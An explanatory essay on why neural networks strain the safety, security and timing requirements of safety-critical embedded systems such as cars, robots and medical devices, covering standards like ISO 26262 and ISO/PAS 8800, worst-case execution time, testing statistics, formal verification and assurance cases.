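# Safety, security and timing failures of machine learning in safety-critical embedded systems

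## What safety-critical systems require and how neural networks are built

A safety-critical embedded system is a computer that is built into a machine and can injure or kill people if it malfunctions. Examples are the computers that control a car's brakes, an industrial robot or an infusion pump. For decades engineers wrote the software for such machines as explicit rules, which an inspector could follow line by line. Manufacturers now also use learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most of these are deep neural networks, which pass an input, such as a camera image, through many layers of simple arithmetic and return a label, a position or a steering angle. According to a survey by Perez-Cerrolaza et al. (2023), AI increasingly supports decisions in which an error can be fatal.

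Developers train a network by running a large set of examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers, often many millions of them, until the average error over those examples is small. A safety engineer needs to know how bad the worst case is and how often it can occur, and neither can be inferred from a small average error.

### The three properties

Giorgio Buttazzo, a professor of computer engineering at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, discusses this conflict in a workshop paper, *Can We Trust AI-Powered Real-Time Embedded Systems?* (2022). In the abstract (NG-RES, 2022), he argues that most of today's AI methods were not designed for safety-critical environments, although industry is already adopting them for self-driving cars, autonomous robots and diagnosis support. He names security, safety and time predictability as the properties that need work.

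In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain what each of the three involves. Buttazzo is a co-author, and the journal version by Nesti and colleagues (2026) repeats this explanation almost word for word.

Safety here concerns wrong outputs that nobody intended. Networks make imperfect predictions, especially on objects absent from the training data, so the surrounding system must detect wrong outputs, exclude them and keep the machine in a safe state. Security concerns attacks on the network's input and on the software around the network, which is large and uses many third-party libraries. A computation is time-predictable if engineers can establish an upper bound on its response time before deployment. The usual software and hardware for neural networks lack this property because their developers optimised for the average case.

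Safety, security and timing failures overlap. A late brake command and a doctored road sign both endanger people, so both are safety failures in the everyday sense. Asking which property fails first makes sense only if "safety" has the narrower meaning that Nesti and colleagues give it, which covers wrong outputs without an attacker. Late outputs then count as timing failures, and attacks as security failures.

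The same group's earlier list, in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* (Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, 2020), also included certifiability, which requires engineers to write all safety-critical software to strict coding standards and a certification authority to approve it. Common neural network frameworks are incompatible with those standards.

Much of this diagnosis comes from one laboratory, and three of the seven people who wrote the 2025 paper have ties to Accelerat, a company that sells a product for the remedy they propose. But researchers elsewhere describe the problem in similar terms. Alcon, Brando and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center note that safety standards for cars and aircraft call for deterministic execution as a basis for arguments about timing, and that AI driving software has several built-in sources of nondeterminism.

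### One camera frame on its way to the brakes

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A camera captures the scene and a network finds the pedestrian in the image. Tracking software links this detection to earlier frames, a planner decides to brake, and a control program issues the command. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026) describe a similar chain for cars with laser scanners in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, and stress that a fault, a delay or a wrong decision in any module may be catastrophic. The end-to-end latency is the time from capturing the sensor data to finishing the command, and the car travels 1.4 metres in each tenth of a second of it.

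A conventional safety engineer first uses speed, braking distance and sensor range to work out a deadline, the latest moment at which the final command must be ready. She then needs the worst-case execution time of every stage, because if one stage has no upper bound, neither does the total. Worst-case execution time is the longest a piece of code can take on given hardware, not its average time or the longest anyone has observed. If the deadline is 300 milliseconds (an invented figure), the worst-case times of all stages, plus the time each result waits for the next stage to pick it up, must total no more than 300 milliseconds.

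The problems begin with the camera, for which engineers would like a certified driver that delivers each image within a known time. Biondi and colleagues point out that drivers for high-performance sensors and their data connections mostly exist only for "rich" operating systems such as Linux. These systems offer many functions and are far from certified, and a machine that runs one may even be connected to the internet.

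The next step is inference, one run of a trained network on one input. It usually runs on an accelerator, a chip or circuit that does the network's arithmetic in parallel. The most common type is the graphics processor, or GPU. The engineer would demand a written specification, code that follows a coding standard, and a time bound here, but she gets a file of trained numbers and a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. A GPU greatly shortens the average response time, but Nesti and colleagues warn that it also makes delays highly variable, even more so when several networks share it and compete for caches, buses and memory. *MultiVic* (2025), which presents a processor with predictable timing, attributes this problem both to the way GPUs execute programs and to interference in shared memory.

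The order in which networks run also matters. *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems* (Buttazzo, 2024) explains that when several networks share a platform, each normally runs to completion without interruption. Suppose a network that reads distant road signs needs 40 milliseconds and has just started. A moment later the car needs to run its pedestrian network, which takes 10 milliseconds and has a deadline of 30. The pedestrian network must wait, so its answer arrives after about 50 milliseconds. It misses its deadline even though both networks performed normally and the chip was fast enough for each. Specialists in real-time systems call this a priority inversion and have studied it extensively in conventional software. The work Buttazzo comments on splits a network into stages so that urgent work can run between them, and gives nearby objects priority over distant ones.

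Some accelerators have more predictable timing than others. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. In *Time-Predictable Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks on FPGA SoCs with Multi-Core DPUs*, Aromolo, Salamini and colleagues describe FPGA-based platforms as having highly predictable timing and low power consumption. The timing problem therefore depends at least partly on which hardware a manufacturer buys.

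A timing error can make a tracker compute the wrong speed, because it estimates speed from the distance an object moves between frames and the time between them. Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.5 metres per second and the software assumes a new frame every 100 milliseconds. If one frame is missing, the next shows the pedestrian 30 centimetres further on. If the software still assumes 100 milliseconds, it computes 3 metres per second, twice the true speed. An engineer would require an accurate capture time on every image and a defined response to missing frames. Common tools can record capture times, but they do not guarantee that frames arrive on schedule.

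The planner then chooses a path around or in front of the objects on its list. For a conventional sensor, the engineer expects a stated error range, such as a distance correct to within 10 centimetres. A typical detection network instead supplies a label, a box around the object and a score between 0 and 1. This score is often not the probability that the detection is correct, although it looks like one.

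Conventional timing requirements apply in full to braking. Biondi and colleagues use a self-driving car's braking command as an example of an output that becomes useless or even dangerous if it comes too late. Such control code should run on a real-time operating system, which lets engineers guarantee when each task runs. Existing driving software does not always do so. *Predictable and Trustworthy AI*, a research summary from Buttazzo's RETIS Lab, discusses Apollo, an open-source autonomous driving framework that runs on Linux because the drivers for its GPUs and sensors may not exist for a real-time system. Apollo's control and actuation modules also run on Linux, which the lab considers unsuitable for certifying them.

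Nesti and colleagues in the Pisa group classify neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and isolate them rather than try to make them trustworthy. They use a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated partitions, each with its own operating system, and confine the network to one partition. In the other, a runtime monitor checks the system as it operates. When a check fails, the monitor triggers a safe reaction that transfers control from the network to a simple, trusted controller. Engineers call this design a Simplex architecture, and the group has tried it on a pendulum and a small rover.

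### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A car can fail to detect a pedestrian even when no part is broken and the code has no errors. Safety engineers call this kind of hazard a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. In a learned component, the usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. Manufacturers try to limit this shift by defining an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. The domain can exclude snow or motorways, but it does little about a pedestrian in a carnival costume when the car is on a permitted street at a permitted speed.

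Unfamiliar objects would be less of a problem if networks reliably flagged them, but most classifiers have no output for doing so. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Do You Know When You Don’t Know Something?* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs that is shown a picture of a bird. A person would see the wings and know at once that the animal is neither. The network cannot use the wings to reject both labels, because no cat or dog in its training set has them.

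The final step of the calculation makes matters worse. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class it knows. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into shares that sum to one. With raw scores z₁ and z₂, the share of the second class is

e^z₂ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂).

Suppose the picture of the bird gets a score of 2 for "cat" and 6 for "dog". Then e² is about 7.4 and e⁶ about 403.4, so the share for "dog" is 403.4 divided by 410.8, or 98.2%. The shares depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of −6 and −2 also give 98.2%, even though both are low. Softmax therefore removes any hint in the overall level of the scores that the object resembles neither class.

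A bird could just as easily produce two similar scores and a share near 50%, so strange objects can get high confidence but do not always. If a mistaken label has a low score, the planner can respond cautiously, for instance by slowing the car until the next frames make the label clearer, but a score of 98.2% gives it no reason to slow down. Developers can add a "none of these" class, but they then need examples of everything the car might meet, which is the original problem.

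Ranjbar and colleagues give a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours, for the strictest level of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. A camera with 30 frames per second delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so a network that errs on one frame in ten thousand would err about eleven times an hour. The comparison is rough. Many errors concern objects that do not matter, and a tracker can bridge a single bad frame. However, an unfamiliar object stays in view for many frames, and the network may well get most of them wrong for the same reason. Good accuracy per frame is therefore weak evidence of a low failure rate per hour.

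An attacker can cause confident errors on purpose. An adversarial input is an input altered to make a network give a wrong or late answer. Nesti and colleagues describe changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give a wrong output with a very high confidence score. They add that printed patches or 3D-printed objects can have a similar effect in the physical world. Biondi and colleagues mention a modified stop sign that a car's network no longer recognises. This attack requires no access to the car's computer, and isolating the network's software does not prevent the wrong answer.

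Improving one property can also weaken another. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) discusses a measure from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, in which several different networks process the same input and vote on the result. Voting makes the result less dependent on any one network, but every extra network competes for the accelerator, and a correct answer must still arrive on time. Biondi and colleagues concede that the redundancy in their own design adds to the timing problem. Ranjbar and colleagues note that security measures can have a similar effect, because encrypting and authenticating messages inside a car takes processor time, and strong cryptography on a small control unit can cause missed deadlines.

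### Cars, robots and medical devices

How much a failure matters depends on the machine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in physical machines, does not assume that the same level of risk is acceptable for all types of machines and uses.

A car has deadlines of tenths of a second, but it can often stop, which gives its designers a simple fallback. A stationary car is usually safer than a moving one with unreliable perception, though it may not be on a motorway or a level crossing.

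A robot works close to people and may touch them deliberately, to hand over a tool or lift a patient. It moves more slowly than a road vehicle, but the distances are also shorter, so there may be very little time between a wrong movement and an injury. Stopping is also a less dependable way to avoid harm, because an arm that freezes can trap a hand and a two-legged robot that loses power falls over.

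Diagnostic devices usually advise a clinician, who can disregard the advice. Deadlines are looser, often minutes or longer, and the main danger is that the clinician accepts a wrong answer. Deadlines are tighter in emergency medicine. *KIRETT* (2025) describes a wearable computer that recommends actions to rescuers during first aid. Its developers had to extend Apache TVM/VTA, a standard toolchain for running networks on small hardware, because its timing was not predictable enough.

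### Three meanings of "fails first"

Engineers who say that one property fails before the others may mean different things, and the evidence for each meaning comes from a different source.

Which requirement fails first in a bench test depends heavily on which stress the experimenter increases. Running more networks on a GPU will cause missed deadlines before it reduces accuracy, while thicker fog in a single network's input images will reduce accuracy without changing the timing. There is no common scale for comparing stresses as different as a fourth network on the chip and a sticker on a road sign.

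Field records such as recalls, crash reports and complaints show which failures are reported most often, but they include only what somebody noticed. Passengers complain when a car brakes for no reason, but an image that arrives 80 milliseconds late leaves no trace unless a log records it. The number of attacks also depends on how many people want to carry one out, so a system that is easy to attack can have a clean record for years.

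The third meaning concerns the order of events in a single accident. Suppose inference runs long, a frame is lost and the tracker computes the wrong speed for a cyclist. The planner then calculates that the cyclist will be clear of the lane, and the car does not brake. A witness would report that the car failed to see the cyclist, and a database would probably list the crash under perception. The first failure, however, was in timing, and investigators would need time-stamped logs from inside the car to find it. Conversely, if the network mislabels a pedestrian for a full second before producing the right label, the brake command comes too late even though every computation met its deadline.

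## What safety standards assume, and what testing and proof can show

A manufacturer has to argue that a car is safe before it goes on sale, when it has no crash records. This argument follows the standard ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, summarise its approach to software as the principle that enough rigour during development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The standard therefore regulates how developers work and does not require them to measure how often the finished software fails.

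### From a hazard to a line of code

For automatic emergency braking, engineers first list the hazards, such as full braking on a motorway with nothing ahead. They rate each hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm. A table in the standard converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). A hazard gets ASIL D only if it has the worst rating on all three scales. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, until ordinary quality management is enough.

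The engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the car shall not brake hard without an obstacle in its path". They refine the goal into requirements for the function, then for its technical design, and finally for hardware and software. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of its goal. A programmer might receive the requirement "send no brake request above 3 m/s² unless two successive radar readings place an object within the stopping distance" (an invented example) and write perhaps ten lines of code for it. A reviewer can check the code against the requirement and follow the chain of requirements back to the hazard. Engineers call this traceability.

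Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in the software part of the standard, including coding guidelines, inspections, tests derived from requirements, and coverage measurements. How strongly the standard recommends each one depends on the ASIL. Coverage measurements show whether the tests run every statement and branch of the code. If no test reaches a line, either a test is missing or the line serves no requirement. The manufacturer collects all this in a safety case, a documented argument that links hazards, requirements and evidence.

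### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The hazard analysis still works for a car with a neural network, since needless braking on a motorway is dangerous whatever software causes it. The software requirement is harder to write. A complete specification of "detect pedestrians" would have to determine, for every possible image, whether it contains a pedestrian. Engineers can write partial rules, for example that a pedestrian is less than 2.5 metres tall and touches the ground. But a child on her father's shoulders doesn't touch the ground, and a statue satisfies both rules without being a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules can only partly define human categories like this one, and that examples are needed for the rest. Developers use machine learning for perception for this reason, so engineers could not supply the missing specification just by taking more care.

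A training set cannot replace a specification, because it contains a finite number of examples that may not represent the rest of the potentially infinite set of cases a specification covers. Training also doesn't count as verification, because it fits the network to those same examples.

Traceability also fails. A detection network may have ten million weights, and a single weight can influence the output for a cyclist, a lorry and an empty road. No weight can be traced to a requirement, and a reviewer learns nothing by inspecting one. Salay and Czarnecki add that a readable network would partly make up for the missing specification, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like and a reviewer could spot bad logic without a written rule.

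Code coverage tests are easy to pass and almost worthless for neural networks. The code that runs a network is mostly loops of multiplication and addition, which are the same for every image. A test with one photograph of an empty car park can run nearly every line without showing how the network handles pedestrians.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the standard's verification and testing methods still applies. They judged each method individually, counted a "highly recommended" method twice as much as a "recommended" one, and averaged over the four ASILs.

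| Condition | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian network has neither a specification nor a readable implementation, and they give no score for that combination. However, a method that needs neither must appear in both rows, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods can remain usable. These shares depend on two researchers' judgement and apply to the standard's first edition. The second edition, also from 2018, still has no specific guidance on AI. An earlier paper from the same group, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), recommended ways to adapt the standard.

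The rules on timing suit neural networks better. ISO 26262 also requires an upper estimate of the software's execution time, which an engineer can produce on suitable hardware because a network usually does the same amount of arithmetic for every image. A separate security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, requires a threat analysis. A manufacturer may still miss a deadline or overlook an attack. But judging by the standards alone, safety in the narrow sense of correct outputs is the hardest of the three to assure, because the manufacturer cannot fully specify what a correct output is.

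### What the newer standards add

ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, addresses functional insufficiencies under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Engineers search for triggering conditions, such as a low sun that blinds the camera, and then improve the design, restrict the operational design domain or test further until they can justify the remaining risk. The standard does not give the number of unknown triggering conditions that remain after the search. While the standard was still in development, Salay and Czarnecki noted that it worked at the whole-vehicle level and had no counterpart to ISO 26262's detailed software rules.

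ISO/PAS 8800:2024 fills part of this gap. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model, while ISO 26262 still covers an ordinary program that prepares the model's input. The new document adds requirements for the AI system and its data, safety analyses of the system's errors, and checks after release that the assumptions made in training still hold. It also lets engineers revise the safety concept of the surrounding system if the AI system cannot meet a requirement, perhaps because suitable test data do not exist.

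Skoglund and colleagues apply the method to a network that estimates the charge of an electric car's battery. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging and, at worst, to gas from the battery in the passenger compartment. A simple monitor without AI can prevent the most critical outcome because it measures voltage and temperature directly. Skoglund and colleagues warn that some safety requirements still apply to the network unless the monitor can step in for every way the network can fail. Monitoring is easier for batteries than for pedestrian detection, because no simple instrument directly measures whether a pedestrian is present. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the manufacturer and its assessor to decide how much evidence is enough.

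ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, applies to all industries. It is a technical report that contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. It sorts AI technology into three classes. In Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In Class II they are not, but other known methods can supply the missing evidence. In Class III, no such methods exist. The report leaves users to decide which class their own network belongs to, and the right class for a neural network that processes camera images is disputed.

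ISO/TS 5083 builds on these documents to cover automated driving as a whole, for cars in which the driver is no longer the fallback. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, doubt that standards alone can justify the safety of a car in which one AI system does all the driving. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, they say there are too few validated standards for such new technology.

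### Aircraft rules and the EU AI Act

Aviation also relies on refining requirements step by step into code. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) concedes that requirements refined this way may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data.

The industry plans to respond with a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. The page of the responsible working group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

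EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with general specifications for trustworthy AI. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses on 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, which Unmanned Airspace reported was planned for 2026, will apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation. The first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. So far, only a draft concept paper from June 2026 covers operations in which no human may be present, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. A company that wants to put a network into a critical flight function today therefore has drafts to work from and must agree the details with the authority.

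The EU AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data governance and human oversight, start later. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products, they were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed this to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For stand-alone high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the duties start on 2 December 2027.

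The Act does not impose these duties directly on cars and aircraft, so neither date on its own obliges a carmaker to meet them for a pedestrian detector. Instead, the Act amends the laws for each sector so that future technical rules take the duties into account. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response.

### What a certificate for a chip covers

Manufacturers can already buy processors with an ASIL D certificate. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) mentions the D45-SE, for which Andes Technology announced certification by the testing company SGS-TÜV Saar in 2025. The paper proposes a framework without experiments, and it repeats the vendor's announcement here. Its list of the processor's protections shows what such a certificate covers. Two cores run the same instructions in lockstep,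 error-correcting codes protect the memory, and other circuits protect the data connections and check for faults.

All of these protections detect hardware that no longer computes correctly. If radiation flips a bit in one core, the two cores' results differ and the chip raises an alarm. Comparing the results can't reveal that the network has mistaken a pedestrian for a lamp post, because both cores compute the same wrong label. Andreasyan and colleagues assign perception failures to ISO 21448.

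A chip vendor usually does not know which car its product will go into, so it works from assumed requirements, for example that the rest of the system reacts to an alarm within a certain time. The carmaker has to check that these assumptions hold in its design. The chip's safety certificate does not give a worst-case execution time for the carmaker's neural network, because that time depends on the network, the compiler and whatever else is using the memory at the same moment.

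### How many hours without a failure

The limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour that Ranjbar and colleagues give for ASIL D, the strictest level of ISO 26262, also concerns hardware. It applies to random faults, such as a transistor wearing out, that violate a safety goal at that level. The standard sets no failure rate for software. Engineers may still use the figure as a target for a complete driving function, then calculate how much driving it would take to show that the function meets it.

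If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁸, the test must be so long that a car with exactly this rate would have only a 5% chance of passing without a failure:

e^(−10⁻⁸ × T) = 0.05, so T = 10⁸ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁸ hours.

A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 20 hours a day, drives 29.2 million hours a year and needs about ten years without a failure to reach the required total. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours, or 16 years.

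Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument for life-critical software, including aircraft software, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation applied it to cars in *Driving to Safety*. They calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

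That is a much easier target. At 25 miles an hour, the average speed that Kalra and Paddock assume, 275 million miles take 11 million hours, and the fleet of 4,000 cars would drive them in under five months. Road driving can therefore provide enough data for a comparison with human drivers, and operators of driverless fleets publish crash rates for this purpose. But the human death rate at this speed is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 27 times the hardware limit.

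The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, so strictly, a company that retrains its network four times a year has to start counting again each time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) refers to statistical methods that carry evidence over from one version to the next, assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption is hard to justify for a retrained network, because training on new pictures can change its response to old ones.

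Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with the driving records. In their made-up example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions on whether to let a manoeuvre continue. It intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses two real dangers. A coarse log would record only that there were four failures. They derive worst-case bounds on how confident an assessor may be, and find that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even if the assessor uses it cautiously. Sometimes it is hard to establish whether the monitor was right. If the car brakes and no accident follows, analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking.

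### Five missed frames

An engineer who cannot wait ten years may try to calculate a low failure rate from smaller measurements. If a network misses a pedestrian in 0.1% of frames, it will miss 108 times an hour at 30 frames per second with a pedestrian always in view. Since the tracker can bridge short gaps, the engineer might assume that the car is in danger only after five misses in a row, which last a sixth of a second. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.3 metres in that time.

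If misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is (10⁻³)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵. At 108,000 frames an hour, that is about one such run in 10¹⁰ hours, a hundredth of the rate the hardware limit allows. If misses are fully correlated, a network that misses the first frame also misses the next four, and the probability is 10⁻³. Even with a moderate correlation, where each miss gives the next frame a 50% chance of being missed too, the probability of five in a row is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, some sixty billion times the independent figure.

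The measured miss rate is 0.1% in all three cases, so a test on separate photographs cannot distinguish them. Developers need to test on continuous video of many different people and count missed pedestrians as well as missed frames. Misses in successive frames are likely to be correlated, because an odd costume or a low sun lasts much longer than one frame. Salako and Muhammad make a similar point about their monitor, calling the assumption of independent decisions an approximation at best.

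Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several programs side by side. Multiplying the programs' failure probabilities requires evidence that they fail independently, and getting that evidence would take as much testing as showing directly that the system meets its target. Knight and Leveson had tested independence in 1986 with 27 programs that different people wrote to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The objection also applies to networks that vote on a result, particularly if their developers trained them on similar images.

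### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof needs no test hours because it covers every input within a defined range. The best-known proofs about neural networks in a safety-critical system concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft computer. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

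Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a tool called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for every network to which the property applies. For another property, it found a counterexample, an encounter in which the network gives advice that the property rules out. It ran out of time on some checks.

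Verification is difficult because each neuron computes max(0, x), so it outputs either 0 or its input x. Once we know which of the two applies to each neuron, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard algorithm, the simplex method (unrelated to the Simplex architecture), can check the property. But 300 neurons with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex extends the simplex method to split a neuron into its two cases only when necessary.

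Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The reason is that such neurons can imitate logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is a logical "or", and 1 − a serves as "not". With these parts one can turn any logical formula into a network, so a tool that was fast for all networks could also decide quickly whether any formula can be true. Computer scientists have looked for such a method for decades, and most believe that none exists. The result concerns the hardest cases, however, and a particular network may be much easier.

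Later tools are much faster. α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the annual competition for neural network verifiers, calculates bounds for many cases at once on a GPU. Such tools settle many of the ACAS Xu questions within seconds and can prove limited properties of image classifiers with millions of weights. Skoglund and colleagues write that most AI models are too opaque for formal methods to establish whether they meet their safety requirements, but that is too sweeping for small networks with meaningful inputs.

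Even there, the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results. Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed inputs that exploit this rounding to make a verified network fail. Proving a property of a single advisory also does not prove that two aircraft will stay apart, because their separation depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond.

Faster proof tools would not solve the main problem with camera networks, which is that nobody can state a general property to prove. An engineer can state the ACAS Xu property because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A camera network's input is a list of brightness values, about six million for a full high-definition colour image, and nobody has a formula for the lists that show a pedestrian.

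Researchers can prove local robustness, which means that for one given photograph, of a pedestrian for example, no change of up to, say, 1% in each pixel alters the label. This is useful against attackers who make tiny changes to the image. It does not cover the same pedestrian two steps further to the left, because that changes many pixels by a large amount. If the network mislabels the original photograph, the proof only establishes that it gives the same wrong label to every image within the 1% limit.

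### Can an assurance case replace the specification?

Many safety researchers accept this but argue that a complete specification of a pedestrian is unnecessary, since people pass driving tests without one. They think the manufacturer should set a measurable performance requirement, justify its data and tests, and present an assurance case, which is a structured argument that outsiders can challenge. An assurance case is a broader form of the safety case in ISO 26262.

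AMLAS, a method from the University of York, turns this idea into a fixed procedure. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) describe its six stages in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Engineers define the safety requirements for the learned component, translate them into requirements for machine learning, justify the data, train the model, verify it and test it inside the complete system. If a stage fails, they go back to an earlier one. The data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete (covering the operating domain).

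For a pedestrian detector, the first requirement might be that the car stops for people on the road within its operational design domain. In the second stage this could become a limit on misses, such as one pedestrian in 10,000 at up to 50 metres. So far the reply works, because the engineer can test this requirement. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets it, she needs about 30,000 separate encounters with pedestrians without a miss, which is a lot of work but feasible. The encounters must be separate because a thousand frames of the same man count as little more than one.

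The lack of a specification is a problem again in the third stage. To show that the data are complete, somebody has to list the kinds of pedestrians, clothing, postures and weather in the operating domain, and that list has no natural end. The 30,000 encounters are good evidence only if they resemble what the car will meet. AMLAS also assumes that the safety requirements given to the component are correct, as Imrie and colleagues explain, so the evidence for them has to come from the wider system's safety case.

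Their own example shows how much depends on this assumption. It is a simulated delivery vehicle with range sensors, far simpler than a car in traffic. One requirement rules out hitting the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably allows collisions in up to a tenth of missions, but a team could read it differently, then train and verify a model perfectly against that reading.

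The SMIRK project applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, and Andreasyan and colleagues cite it as a complete safety case for a learned component. The developers worked in a simulator and deliberately chose a minimal operational design domain. Because they placed the simulated pedestrians themselves, they knew every kind that could appear. The project shows that engineers can carry out the AMLAS procedure from beginning to end, but the completeness of the data would be much harder to defend on a public street.

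Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, addresses this weakness more directly. It requires an assurance case to contain "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater for the claim that the network detects pedestrians might be that the test data include nobody in a wheelchair in the rain. The developers must refute each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk. Chen and colleagues, who build on the framework, list weaknesses in how it measures confidence, deals with remaining doubt and guards against confirmation bias. They also say it lacks a standard way to break a claim down so that no relevant argument is left out, and they propose templates that cover each phase of development under headings such as people, machines, methods and environment. Developers using these templates must still identify the specific defeaters under each heading themselves.

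Assurance cases also depend on the motives of the people who write them. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw up the diagrams to document decisions they have already made. The consequences can be grave even without machine learning. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found the aircraft's safety case full of errors. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years.

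## Bench measurements of how long inference takes

An assurance case also needs evidence about timing. An engineer can run the network on the chip and time it, but the times can vary a lot. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports ten runs of one network on an NVIDIA GPU, which took between 16 and 54 milliseconds and averaged 24. The paper attributes the variation to the hardware alone, because the program had no branches and no loops of varying length.

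Bench measurements like this one use recorded or simulated sensor data on a laboratory computer. They leave out the heat, vibration and live sensors of a moving vehicle, but the experimenter can change one condition at a time and see how it affects the timing.

### Why the same network takes different times

Most neural networks that process camera images do the same arithmetic for every image, but the amount of work in the steps that follow depends on what the image shows. A detection network may put several overlapping boxes around one pedestrian. An ordinary program then removes the duplicates, and the simplest method compares every box with every other. K boxes form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 boxes need 499,500. An image of a crowded street therefore takes longer to process than one of an empty street, and attackers can slow the system down with inputs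 that produce huge numbers of boxes.

The CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor, usually starts each run on the GPU, and small delays on the CPU change when the run finishes. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) moved the loop that starts each run onto the GPU. For three image classifiers, this reduced the spread of finishing times by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, even though the CPU loop it replaced already had its own processor core.

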